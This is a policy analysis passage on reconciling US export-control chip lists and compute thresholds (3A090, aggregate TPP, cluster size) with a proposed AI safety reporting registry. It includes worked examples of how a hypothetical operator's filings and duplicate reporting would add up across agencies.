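| Method | BIS adds memory to 3A090 | BIS raises its thresholds so that the H100 leaves the list | Work needed to realign the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Safety law does not cover memory | Safety law still covers the H100 | Congress or the regulator adopts a newer copy |
| Moving reference | Safety law covers memory | Safety law no longer covers the H100 | None |
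| Independent test | Safety law does not cover memory | Safety law still covers the H100 | The regulator revises its test |

S. 5616 does not make clear which kind of reference it uses, because it lists codes without adding "as amended" or a date. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court restated a rule of thumb that a reference to a specific section of a statute usually means the text at the time of enactment, while a reference to a general body of law includes later changes to that law. The codes are specific, but they belong to a regulation that BIS often amends, so a court could decide either way. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an earlier draft of the Chip Security Act, partly addressed this problem by adding "or any successor" after each code. Those words cover an entry that is renumbered, but they do not clearly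 cover one whose content changes under the same number.

A safety law could also use a moving reference for additions only. Products that BIS added to the export list would be covered automatically, but products it removed would stay in the safety registry until the safety regulator agreed to drop them. The lists could then differ only in products that BIS had removed, and both agencies could see which those were.

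### What an export list leaves out

Even a perfectly synchronised export list would omit hardware that matters for safety. BIS sets thresholds to separate chips worth controlling from ordinary trade. It judges each chip mainly on its own, while a safety regulator has to consider what all the chips in a data center can do together.

A data-center chip with a TPP of 1,500 is below the speed thresholds in 3A090, but about 106,000 of them would have the same aggregate TPP as 10,000 H100s. They would need far more space, electricity and networking, so a developer who can buy H100s has little reason to use them. But a company that already owns older chips might well put them to work, and a registry based on 3A090 would record no chips at that site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the export controls, which depend on someone being able to stop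 a restricted company from combining weaker chips but provide no means of doing so.

Export rules also make exceptions for particular markets and quantities, and the type of exception determines whether a safety law that borrows the export code still covers the product. An exclusion written into a list entry takes the product off the list, so the safety law loses it too. A licence exception lets an exporter ship without a licence but doesn't change the product's code. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence exception for small amounts of computing power, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. The November 2026 rule removed that exception, but while it existed the chips were still 3A090 items, so a safety registry that used the code could have recorded all of them.

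A chip that a company designs for its own data centers can meet the technical description in 3A090. But S. 5616 placed its chip duties on sellers, and a company that installs its own chips has no customer to check. The factory that makes the chips might count as a seller, since the bill does not define the word. Even then, the bill required checks only on foreign customers, so the factory would not have had to check an American designer.

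To fix this, the duty would have to fall on whoever installs or holds the chips, since changing the list of codes would not work. S. 5616 did that for large data centers, because it defined them by computing capacity instead of by ECCN. In-house chips and weaker chips would have counted towards that capacity, but the owner's report would not have shown which kind the data center held.

### Counting chips, boards, servers and racks

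Two registries can agree on which products are covered and still record different quantities if they count different units. A factory ships individual chips, a manufacturer mounts several on a board and puts the board in a server, and a data center buys the servers in racks. The export control code can also change, from 3A090 for the chip to 4A090 for the server.

According to National Law Review, a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is already subject to US export rules stays subject to them when it is built into a foreign-made board or server. The US Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act likewise covers any data-center product that contains a covered chip.

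Take a rack with four servers, each of which has one board carrying eight H100s:

| Unit | Quantity in the rack | TPP of each unit | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 32 | 15,832 | 506,624 |
| Board | 4 | 126,656 | 506,624 |
| Server | 4 | 126,656 | 506,624 |
| Rack | 1 | 506,624 | 506,624 |

The total is the same in every row as long as the record uses one unit throughout, but mixing units causes errors. Suppose an exporter's monthly report lists a quantity of 125, with a TPP of 15,832. If the 125 are chips, the shipment totals about 2 million TPP. If they are eight-chip servers and the exporter entered the TPP of a single chip, the true total is about 15.8 million, which is above the November 2026 rule's limit for restricted companies. An official should be able to catch the mistake, but only by looking up the product name and stock number in the report.

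Racks are the worst unit to count because their contents vary. One rack may hold 32 chips, while NVIDIA also sells a rack with 72 of its newer chips. Operators also move servers between racks and replace failed boards. None of this would distort a count of chips, so both registries should use the chip as their basic unit and record the server and rack as its current location.

The two agencies also need to agree on what counts as one chip. Some makers put two pieces of silicon into one package and sell it as a single product. If one agency counts packages and the other counts pieces of silicon, the second will record twice as many chips for the same TPP. Counting packages is simpler because buyers receive whole packages and inspectors can see them.

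### One common list or a common core

The two authorities could adopt a single list, or they could agree on a common core and let each add items of its own.

A single list takes less work. Exporters already classify their products by ECCN for BIS, so they would know at once whether a safety duty applied. BIS would settle doubtful cases for both registries, and any difference between the two totals would point to a missing or false report instead of a difference in definitions. A new safety regulator with few engineers might reasonably start with a single list.

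A single list would have to leave out things one agency needs or include things the other doesn't. BIS, for example, has reasons to track memory because export controls on it slow the development of advanced chips abroad, but a safety regulator learns little from memory that has not yet been attached to a processor. The safety regulator may need to count older chips in a large data center, and putting those on the export list could create licence requirements for ordinary trade.

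A common core avoids this by marking each addition with the registry that uses it. The AI OVERWATCH Act already does something similar within one law: it defines a broad group of "covered" chips and marks a more powerful group inside it as "restricted". For the two registries, the list might look like this:

| Hardware | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips under 3A090.a and 3A090.b, products under 4A090, hardware under all matching .z codes | Core | Both agencies need to know who holds them |
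| High-bandwidth memory sold separately (3A090.c) | Export only | It has no computing capacity of its own |
| Weaker AI chips in large data centers | Safety only | Together they can train a large model |
| Other products under 3A001 and 4A003 | Neither registry | BIS controls them for other reasons |

In-house chips that meet the 3A090 description belong in the core, and weaker ones belong with other weaker chips, so in-house chips don't need a separate mark.

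The core has its own drawbacks. Companies must check the marks as well as the code, and each addition gives the agencies another definition to maintain. The agencies could make so many additions that the core meant little. The condition "in large data centers" also makes coverage depend on where a chip is, so a chip could enter the safety registry when its owner moved it to a bigger site.

The common core is still the better choice for the United States, because the existing texts differ for lasting reasons. A single list would hide those differences, and officials would rediscover them whenever the two registries' totals didn't match. Each entry should include the date it took effect. Otherwise, an official who found memory chips in the records for 2025 but not for 2023 could mistake a change in the list for a change in the market.

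## Aligning thresholds for clusters and cloud customers

Two authorities can agree on which chips to count and still disagree about how many are enough to matter. Neither cares much about one H100 in a university laboratory, so each sets a threshold and ignores anything below it. The U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 had two thresholds, and the November 2026 rule has another. Each applies to a different quantity.

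| | Training threshold | Cluster threshold | Customer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | S. 5616 | S. 5616 | November 2026 rule |
| Amount | More than 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations a second | More than 12 million aggregate TPP |
| What it measures | Operations that went into one model | Top speed of the machines in one place | Computing capacity that restricted companies can use |
| Who has to measure it | Developer | Data-center owner | Hardware supplier or data-center operator |

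Restricted companies are again those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.

### Why the thresholds do not convert into one another

The training threshold is a total number of operations and the cluster threshold is a speed, so converting one into the other requires a length of time. Suppose a restricted company rents 1,000 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chips can perform at most 3.6 × 10^21 operations in an hour and 3.1 × 10^25 in a year, which is nearly a third of the training threshold. An hour-long rental and a year-long rental both count as 15.8 million TPP under the customer threshold. National Law Review quotes the rule as applying when a data center "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'", and the quoted passage sets no minimum period.

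The cluster threshold applies to the total speed of the chips in a building, while the customer threshold applies to the total speed of the chips that restricted companies can use. A data center with 30,000 H100s and no restricted customers therefore has a total of zero under the customer threshold. A data center that rents all of its 800 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent supplies 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the customer threshold, but it has less than 1 percent of the speed needed to reach the cluster threshold.

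Unlike the other two measures, TPP also weights each operation by its bit length. Twelve million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.5 × 10^18 in 8-bit. Dividing TPP by bit length works for the H100 because it reaches the same TPP in both formats. A chip that reaches its highest TPP in 4-bit arithmetic performs fewer 16-bit operations a second than that TPP divided by 16.

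In 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster threshold equals 1.6 billion TPP, about 133 times the customer threshold of 12 million TPP. Restricted companies that used 12 million TPP continuously would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The low customer threshold fits the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s aim of stopping companies from getting around its export restrictions.

A few hundred chips can matter for safety too. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a much lower training threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) left those models to a separate survey. The 1,000 rented H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about 28 hours, so a rental that BIS examines for export reasons could also interest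 a safety regulator.

Even the training threshold has two versions. S. 5616 counted all the computing used to train a model, while the 2024 proposal counted the operations in a single training run. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text, then the same number for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, exceeds the threshold in S. 5616. It would exceed the proposal's threshold only if the two stages counted as one run. BIS included both kinds of training but defined a run as "any process" by which a model learns from data, so the developer could have argued that each stage was a separate run.

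### One operator under three sets of rules

A hypothetical American company has 30,000 H100s in Virginia and 30,000 in Malaysia. A network links the two sites, and the company rents 1,000 of the Malaysian chips to a firm with a Chinese parent company. The next table gives the sites' theoretical speed in operations per second. "Dense" means without sparsity, a shortcut that NVIDIA's highest advertised figure assumes.

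| Way of counting | Each site | Both sites |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | 3.0 × 10^19 | 5.9 × 10^19 |
| Dense 8-bit | 5.9 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

The cluster threshold is 10^20. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the company is under the threshold even when its sites are added together. In dense 8-bit arithmetic, each site is under but the total is over. In 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, each site is over by itself. The result therefore depends on how a text counts operations and whether it combines the sites.

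| Text | Machines that count together | Dense 16-bit | Dense 8-bit | 8-bit with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Each site alone | Under | Under | Both sites over |
| BIS proposal of 2024, if the link is fast enough | Both sites | Under | Over | Excluded by the text |
| BIS proposal of 2024, if the link is too slow | Each site alone | Under | Under | Excluded by the text |

The rental is easier to assess because TPP already fixes the bit length and excludes sparsity, so the company and BIS should get the same number. One thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000, which exceeds 12 million, so the company needs a licence. To avoid needing one, it would have to cut the rental to 757 chips.

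If S. 5616 had become law and the Under Secretary had counted dense operations, the company would not have had to report either site. Yet the Virginia site alone could perform 10^26 operations in 39 days at its theoretical peak, or in a little over three months at 40 percent of that peak. A cluster threshold of 10^20 therefore omits some sites that can train a model above the training threshold in an ordinary length of time.

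The Future of Life Institute's alternative threshold of 10^19 would cover both sites however one counted. But it would also apply to any site with about 10,000 H100s, measured in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so the regulator would have to handle many more reports.

### Bit length and counting rules

S. 5616 refers to "integer or floating-point operations", which covers arithmetic of any bit length. It doesn't mention sparsity or specify whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would count two. An owner who counted one would halve every figure in the first table above. For a single site, the possible readings range from 1.5 × 10^19 to 1.2 × 10^20, a factor of eight.

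The proposal also left the bit length open. A company could argue for 16 bits because that has long been a common training format. The regulator could reply that a "theoretical maximum" means the chip's fastest format, and developers now train some large models partly in 8-bit arithmetic. Both readings are reasonable, so the text needs to specify the bit length.

BIS has dealt with this problem before. Its older formula for computer exports gave high scores to machines that performed many operations on short numbers. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS replaced it with one based on 64-bit arithmetic, which it judged the most meaningful measure of high-performance computing for export control. That formula would suit AI chips badly, because they do most of their work on much shorter numbers. But the change shows that an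 agency can write a rule around the precision that matches the use it worries about.

The simplest solution for the cluster threshold is to use aggregate TPP. Lawmakers would have to choose between 800 million, which equals 10^20 operations a second at 8 bits, and 1.6 billion, which equals the same speed at 16 bits. The invented company's two sites have about 475 million TPP each, or 950 million together, so the company would exceed the lower threshold only if the law combined the sites and would stay below the higher one either way. Its owner and the regulator could still disagree about whether to combine the sites, but not about how to calculate their total.

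TPP has a weakness here because it uses each chip's best format. A new chip with very fast 4-bit arithmetic could have a high TPP without being any faster at the formats developers use for training. A safety regulator could address this by also recording each chip model's dense 16-bit speed, which it would need to look up only once per model.

### Which sites count together

The texts also differ on when separate machines form one cluster.

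| Text | Machines count together if | Network speed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2023 (revoked) | They are in one data center and connected | Over 100 gigabits a second |
| BIS proposal of 2024 | They are "transitively connected" | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| S. 5616 | They are "physically co-located" | Over 100 gigabits a second, given as an included case |
| November 2026 rule | They are at one site, or at sites that share resources and workloads | None |

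In 2024, BIS proposed tripling the order's network speed threshold and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one place. "Transitively connected" machines can be linked through other machines, so if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. A fast enough link between Virginia and Malaysia could have made the company's two sites one cluster. But the proposal required "data center networking", and a company could have argued that an intercontinental cable didn't qualify.

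S. 5616 returned to wording close to the executive order's. It covered co-located machines with enough computing capacity, "including those connected by" a fast network. The odd change is the word "including", which suggests that machines on slower networks count too. On that reading, an owner of thousands of poorly connected servers would have had to report a site that could not train a large model efficiently.

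The bill also didn't define "physically co-located". Large operators often put several buildings on one campus, and some put them a few miles apart. If four buildings each held 30,000 H100s, each could perform about 3 × 10^19 dense 16-bit operations a second, and all four together about 1.2 × 10^20. An owner could have avoided the duty by treating every building as a separate site.

A network speed threshold is hard to apply unless the text states what it measures. Suppose an eight-chip server has eight network links of 200 gigabits a second each. A single link is below BIS's threshold of 300, but the server's total is 1,600. Neither the proposal nor S. 5616 specifies which figure counts. An operator could also easily avoid the threshold by installing links just below it.

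The units can also cause errors. Until 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's chip test included a link-speed requirement, which Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists as 600 gigabytes a second. A byte is eight bits, so that is 4,800 gigabits a second, 16 times the network speed in the 2024 proposal.

The November 2026 rule treats links differently. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, linked data centers have physical or digital networks that let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Many cloud companies run their sites this way so that service continues when one site fails. Links can meet this definition even if they are too slow for training one model across all the sites. Slow links matter to BIS because it wants to know how much computing power restricted companies can obtain in total. The speed of a link matters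 a great deal to a safety regulator, which wants to know which machines can work on one job.

Companies may change their networks because of the export rule. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. Suppose an operator rents 700 H100s to restricted companies at each of two Malaysian sites. If the sites are linked, the total is 22.2 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. The operator could disconnect them without moving any chips, leaving each site under the threshold at 11.1 million. A safety regulator that counted connected machines would then record two smaller clusters instead of one. That change in its records would reflect export law as much as any change in what the operator could train.

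An older part of the export regulations uses physical volume to decide which machines count as one system. KPMG (2022) quotes the regulations' definition of a supercomputer: a system capable of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. A room 65 feet long, 64 feet wide and 10 feet high has that volume, and about 1,500 H100s in it would meet the 64-bit test.

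This definition specifies the numerical precision and gives an inspector something to measure. But it is poorly suited to finding large training clusters, because they fill many such rooms and can span several buildings. A fixed volume also becomes outdated as manufacturers fit more chips into each rack.

### Foreign sites and rented capacity

S. 5616 set no geographical limit on its reporting duty for data-center owners. But US courts usually presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the Malaysian site might not have counted.

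BIS's 2024 proposal was more specific and applied to companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. A subsidiary, unlike a branch, is a separate company and may be organised under foreign law. If the invented company held its Malaysian chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, it could have argued that only the 30,000 chips in Virginia counted. The same chips could therefore be over or under the threshold depending on how the company owned them.

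By contrast, National Law Review concludes that the text of the November 2026 rule does not cover computing power rented from a site inside the United States. If the invented company moved its Chinese-owned customer to 1,000 chips in Virginia, the 15.8 million TPP would no longer trigger the new control.

The answer is less certain if the customer uses 500 chips at each site. The Malaysian half supplies only 7.9 million TPP, so the company would exceed the threshold only if the Virginia half also counted. National Law Review's reading suggests it does not count. But as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes it, the definition of linked data centers depends on how sites are connected and does not mention where they are.

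The rule also does not clearly settle whether to combine the computing power rented to different customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to each of three unrelated restricted companies. Each receives 6.3 million TPP, and together they receive 19 million. The rule's reference to "companies" in the plural supports using the combined total, and a cautious operator will probably do so. Until BIS decides, two operators with identical customers could reach different conclusions about whether they need a licence.

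Shared chips are even harder to count, because the rule also covers unrestricted customers that provide models to restricted companies. Suppose such a customer runs a model on 20,000 H100s in Malaysia for thousands of users, and one Chinese company accounts for 5 percent of the use. If the customer assigns chips in proportion to use, the Chinese company receives the equivalent of 1,000 H100s and exceeds the threshold. If the model counts as one service, the company has access to all 20,000. The company's share of use may also change every hour, so BIS would have to specify a counting method and an averaging period before anyone could check the figure.

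The export rules measure rented capacity in two other ways. One is in the older § 744.23, which BIS reads as covering a restricted company that uses more than half of a data center's computing power, whatever the amount. Such a company renting 250 of the 400 H100s at a small site would be covered because it uses 62.5 percent of the site's computing power, even though its chips total less than 4 million TPP. The invented company's customer uses only 3.3 percent of the Malaysian site, so it falls well below this threshold.

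The deadline for existing services uses the other measure. It applies to data centers that already supply a "significant" volume of computing power. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't define the word, though BIS seems to regard the 12-million threshold as significant. It is unclear whether the deadline applies to a data center that supplies 600 H100s, or 9.5 million TPP. A registry should therefore record the amount supplied, not only whether it exceeded a limit.

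### How thresholds age

A fixed threshold covers more companies as chips improve, because companies need fewer chips to reach it. National Law Review estimates the TPP of the B200, a newer NVIDIA chip, at about 36,000. The next table uses that estimate and the H100's TPP of 15,832 to show roughly how many chips reach each threshold at their theoretical peak.

| Threshold | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|
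| More than 12 million TPP | 758 | 334 |
| 10^20 operations a second, dense 16-bit | 101,000 | 44,400 |
| 10^20 operations a second, dense 8-bit | 50,500 | 22,200 |
| 10^20 operations a second, dense 4-bit | No 4-bit format | 11,100 |
| 10^26 operations in 90 days, dense 16-bit | 13,000 | 5,700 |

National Law Review puts the customer threshold at 223 chips for the newer B300. A company can therefore cross a threshold by replacing its chips with newer ones. A restricted company that rents 700 H100s receives 11.1 million TPP, and it would receive 25.2 million if it replaced each H100 with a B200.

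The 4-bit row shows a second way that thresholds age. If a threshold doesn't specify a bit length, it becomes easier to reach when a manufacturer adds a faster format, even if the chip is no faster in the older formats. An owner of 12,000 B200s could be above the cluster threshold in S. 5616 if 4-bit arithmetic counts, but far below it otherwise.

A threshold set in electrical power, by contrast, becomes looser as chips do more work per watt, because a site can have much more computing power and stay below the limit. According to National Law Review, BIS guidance of May 2025 told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can run about 7,000 of them, or roughly 113 million TPP. A power figure is still useful as a check, because an electricity company can confirm it without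 access to the building.

If better training methods let developers get the same abilities from a model with fewer operations, a dangerous model may fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Better chips let more companies train above it, including companies whose models pose little risk. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports but might leave out more of the dangerous models, while lowering it would cover those models along with many harmless ones.

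The two sets of proposals would have updated their thresholds for different reasons. BIS wrote in 2024 that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. It expected the number of companies to grow and noted that updating the thresholds might limit that growth. S. 5616 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress any recommended changes at least every two years, based on whether models could pose chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks. Two agencies following these approaches could respond to the same improvement in chips by moving their thresholds in opposite directions.

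The review in S. 5616 also covered only the definition of a model, not the cluster threshold, and Congress would have had to pass a new law to change either number. BIS can act faster and could change the 12-million threshold once the comment period ends. Morrison Foerster identifies that threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for companies to comment on.

If BIS updated its threshold but the safety law stayed the same, a safety regulator could lose information. Suppose BIS raised the limit to 36 million TPP so that restricted companies could rent 1,000 B200s without a licence. The invented company could then keep renting 1,000 H100s without applying for a licence. A safety regulator that relied on licence applications to learn about large foreign customers would no longer hear about this one, although the company could do as much with the chips as before.

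The reverse could happen if only the safety regulator raised its cluster threshold, say tenfold to 10^21 operations a second, to keep the number of registered sites manageable. Both of the invented company's sites would then drop out of the safety registry under every counting method in the tables above. BIS would still require a licence for the rental, but its record would cover 1,000 of the 60,000 chips. An official who compared the registries might wrongly conclude that the company had closed most of its data centers.

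Tying both thresholds to the speed of the newest chips would keep them aligned automatically, but it would suit export control better than safety. Export control aims partly to preserve a lead, so BIS has some reason to let its limit rise as American companies obtain better hardware. A safety regulator has less reason to do so, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous even when other companies have larger clusters. The agencies should therefore be able to change their thresholds separately, provided each first checks what the other would lose.

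That check requires more than a list of who is above the current limits. Either agency can calculate the effect of a new threshold before adopting it if the records show the model and number of chips at each site, the links between sites, and how many chips each large customer rents and for how long. With the same records, it can also apply the new threshold to earlier years and distinguish companies that grew from those that entered or left the registry because the rule changed.

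## Measuring and cutting double reporting

A company above both authorities' thresholds would describe many of the same chips to each of them. Some of its answers would repeat the same facts, but others would give different facts about the same hardware, and deleting those would lose information. Anyone who wants to reduce double reporting should therefore first compare the forms line by line.

### Comparing the forms

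The comparison has to assume a safety form, so it uses a quarterly report that combines the chip records the Future of Life Institute asked for with the questions on training and security that BIS planned to send developers in 2024. For export control, it uses the actual monthly report under the November 2026 rule, whose fields National Law Review lists.

A field counts as double reporting if the correct answer on one registry's form is also correct on the other's, and the two answers would still match if the facts changed.

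| Field | Monthly export report | Quarterly safety report (assumed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and stock number | Required | Required | True duplicate |
| TPP of one chip | Required | Required | True duplicate |
| Ultimate parent of the data center's owner | Required | Required | True duplicate |
| Company name | Parties to the transaction | Operator of the site | Legal entities may differ |
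| Quantity | Items in one transaction | Chips installed at the end of the quarter | Different quantities |
| Location | Ultimate destination | Address of the building | May differ in detail |
| Users | Additional end users | Large cloud customers | Different groups |
| Date | Date of the transaction | Date of the count | Different events |
| Control-list code (ECCN) | Required | Not required | Export only |
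| Network links, training runs, security | Not required | Required | Safety only |

The three fields that are true duplicates rarely change, so a company could enter them once and reuse them. Removing them from one form would save only a few minutes. The fields that only look alike need more care, quantity most of all.

Export reports count the chips a company ships to a site, and safety reports count the chips the site holds, so the two can differ and both be right. Suppose a company ships 500 chips to its Malaysian site in each of January, February and March. Its export reports show 1,500 new chips. On 31 March, 300 of those chips are still in a warehouse, and the company has retired 200 older ones, so its safety reports show an increase of only 1,000, from 30,000 chips at New Year to 31,000. If the agencies merged the two fields, they would lose either the shipment figure or the stock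 figure. They need to keep both and add a line where the company explains the difference of 500.

Some repetition within BIS's records is useful too. The licence requirement for Malaysia covers transfers within the country as well as exports. If an exporter sends 500 chips to a server assembler in Malaysia and the assembler passes them to an American-owned data center, BIS could receive two reports on the same 500 chips. Removing one report as a duplicate would erase the assembler from the chips' history, though adding the two together would count the chips twice.

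The forms also differ in timing. In 2024, BIS wanted each notification to cover the following six months, so a notice due on 15 April would have listed activities planned until 15 October. A planned cluster would appear in the safety record months before any of its chips appeared in an export report, or without them ever appearing in one if the cluster was cancelled.

### One company's filings in a year

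The American company with linked sites of 30,000 H100s each in Virginia and Malaysia shows how the filings add up. Suppose it adds 500 chips in Malaysia every month and has cut its rental to the Chinese-owned firm to 700 chips, a rental that needs no licence. Suppose also that a safety regulator covers the company and follows the timetable in BIS's 2024 proposal, with a notification and a set of written questions each quarter.

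| Filing | Company ships its own chips | Suppliers ship the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly export reports | 12 | 0 |
| Quarterly safety notifications (assumed) | 4 | 4 |
| Answers to the regulator's questions (assumed) | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

The totals differ because the exporter files the monthly report. In the right-hand column, the suppliers file with BIS and the operator files with the safety regulator, so no company reports twice, although the government still receives two sets of reports on the same chips. According to Katten, each monthly deadline depends on a transaction in the previous month, which suggests that a month without shipments needs no report. With one shipment a quarter, the total in the left-hand column would fall from 20 to 12.

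Different assumptions would raise the totals. If a regulator wanted a separate report for each site, the assumed filings would rise from 8 to 16. If the company went back to renting out 1,000 chips, it would also need to file at least one licence application, and new shipments to that site would need a licence under the data-center control.

Even in the left-hand column, few chips get reported twice. The export reports cover the 6,000 chips that the company sends to Malaysia in the year, while the safety reports cover all of the about 66,000 chips at both sites. Roughly one chip in eleven appears in both sets, and the Virginia chips appear only in the safety reports.

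The company could also have to file nearly empty reports. Under the 2024 proposal, a company that reported an activity would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. A company that bought one large cluster and then stopped would have filed eight times in two years about one purchase, in addition to answering questions.

The proposal would also have reduced repetition. Companies that had fully answered the mandatory survey BIS sent in January 2024 would have reported only additions and changes from then on. A safety regulator could easily copy that method by sending each company its last report to correct.

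### What the official estimates measure

BIS estimated that complying with its 2024 proposal would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. It didn't say how many respondents that estimate covered, so the hours per company can't be calculated from it. If it covered 15 companies, the most that BIS thought exceeded the thresholds, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter. If it covered five, each would spend 1,000 hours a year.

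BIS also estimated a single total for very different kinds of work. An engineer can look up a cluster's speed in an afternoon, but describing how a company protects its model weights or writing up red-teaming results takes people from several departments. BIS did not break the hours down by question, but the harder questions probably account for most of the hours, and the export report includes none of those questions. Merging the two forms would therefore probably remove a much larger share of the fields than of the hours.

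A second official figure concerns the Remote Access Security Act, the House bill that would extend BIS's powers to rented computing. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act* puts the cost to companies above $206 million, the level at which federal law treats a mandate on private companies as large. That total includes both compliance costs and revenue that companies would lose in foreign markets, so it can't be used as an estimate of the cost of paperwork.

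The office also estimated that BIS would need seven more full-time employees, at $240,000 a year each, to finish regulations, process licence applications and find companies that exported without a licence. Seven people could not also check a large volume of safety reports, so a joint system would need its own staff.

The official estimate of how many hours a filing takes under a new rule normally appears in the rule's paragraph on the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that governs federal forms. A company can check the estimate by timing its staff on one real filing and recording the hours for each field. These figures would help BIS more in comments on the November 2026 rule than a general complaint about burden.

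Supporters of reporting have asked for more of it in some ways. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment on the 2024 proposal, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, worried that quarterly reports would miss sudden breakthroughs. It recommended letting BIS request reports between the regular dates, and it also wanted a voluntary channel for reports from employees and outside parties. Both ideas would add filings, though the voluntary channel would add none for the company itself.

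The request for extra reports is reasonable for training, where a developer may discover a dangerous ability in a week, but less justified for hardware. A cluster of 50,000 chips takes months to order and install, so a quarterly count with advance notice of large purchases would rarely miss such a cluster.

### Customer checks

The repetition most worth removing is in the questions data centers are asked, not in the two reports. The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to ask about a foreign data center's customer checks, so a data center that buys from five suppliers may have to answer five sets of questions about the same customers. A safety regulator that required cloud reporting would add a sixth set.

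The six sets of questions would probably not match. S. 5616 would have required information on a foreign customer's beneficial owners. The November 2026 rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and Holland & Knight think a note in the rule extends "parent" from ownership to control.

Suppose a local parent company owns 70 percent of a cloud customer in Singapore, and the ultimate parent is also in Singapore. An investor who lives in China owns the other 30 percent and can veto the budget. A list of beneficial owners would probably include the investor, and the veto might count as control. If the data center's customer file has a single box marked "owner", the answer will be wrong for at least one of the authorities. Separate lines for the parent, the shareholders and any special rights would serve both.

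Katten advises operators to track how much computing power they allocate to each group of related customers across linked sites. If these records include start and end dates, an operator can calculate the TPP that restricted companies have on a given day, which BIS needs, and the chip-hours each customer used in a quarter, which a safety regulator would want. Operators have to keep much of this information anyway to comply with the export rule. A safety regulator would save them more work by accepting the same records than by removing a few boxes from a chip report.

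### Other authorities with claims on the same data center

Energy and environmental agencies may also want reports from these sites. Senator Mark Warner introduced the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S. 5054, in July 2026. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the bill would apply to any data center with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it is used for AI. Existing sites would report their electricity and water use to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency every year. New sites would send estimates at least 180 days before opening.

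At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, the company's Virginia site needs about 42 megawatts and would be covered. States could also choose to receive the disclosures directly and request related information themselves, so Virginia might become another recipient.

A registry could estimate chip counts from these reports, although the reports would not include them. At full load, the Virginia site would use about 368,000 megawatt-hours a year. Dividing that figure by the hours in a year, and then by 1.4 kilowatts per chip, gives 30,000 H100s. The estimate would be too high if the site also ran ordinary servers and too low if many chips stood idle, but a registry could use it to catch large errors.

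S. 5054 would require the two energy agencies to publish the reports, but BIS promised in 2024 to keep companies' answers confidential under the Defense Production Act. If the bill became law, a competitor could use a public website to estimate part of what a company had told the safety regulator in confidence. King & Spalding thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends, but expects the issues may return in 2027.

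S. 5061, a companion bill in Senator Warner's package, would create one more registry, a public list of frontier models kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Developers would have to register their models there before putting them on the market. A company that trains models in its own data centers could then have to give its name and corporate details to several federal agencies for separate purposes. A shared company identifier would help with all of these filings.

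Malaysia may also ask about these chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), a small news outlet. Import reports would resemble BIS's monthly reports, but their dates would differ. Chips that leave California on 29 January and arrive on 3 February would count as January exports in the US records and February imports in Malaysia's. Officials should compare the two records shipment by shipment, because the monthly totals will often disagree.

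### The precedent of cyber incident reporting

The US government has already measured overlapping duties to report cyber incidents. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that it had found 52 such federal requirements, in force or proposed. Agencies defined incidents differently and set different deadlines. The department offered them a model definition, timeline and form, but could not make independent regulators adopt them.

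Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, companies in sectors such as energy and finance would have a new duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department. To avoid duplicate reports, the act exempts a company that must already report "substantially similar" information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time. The exemption applies only if CISA has an agreement with that agency and a working way to receive the reports.

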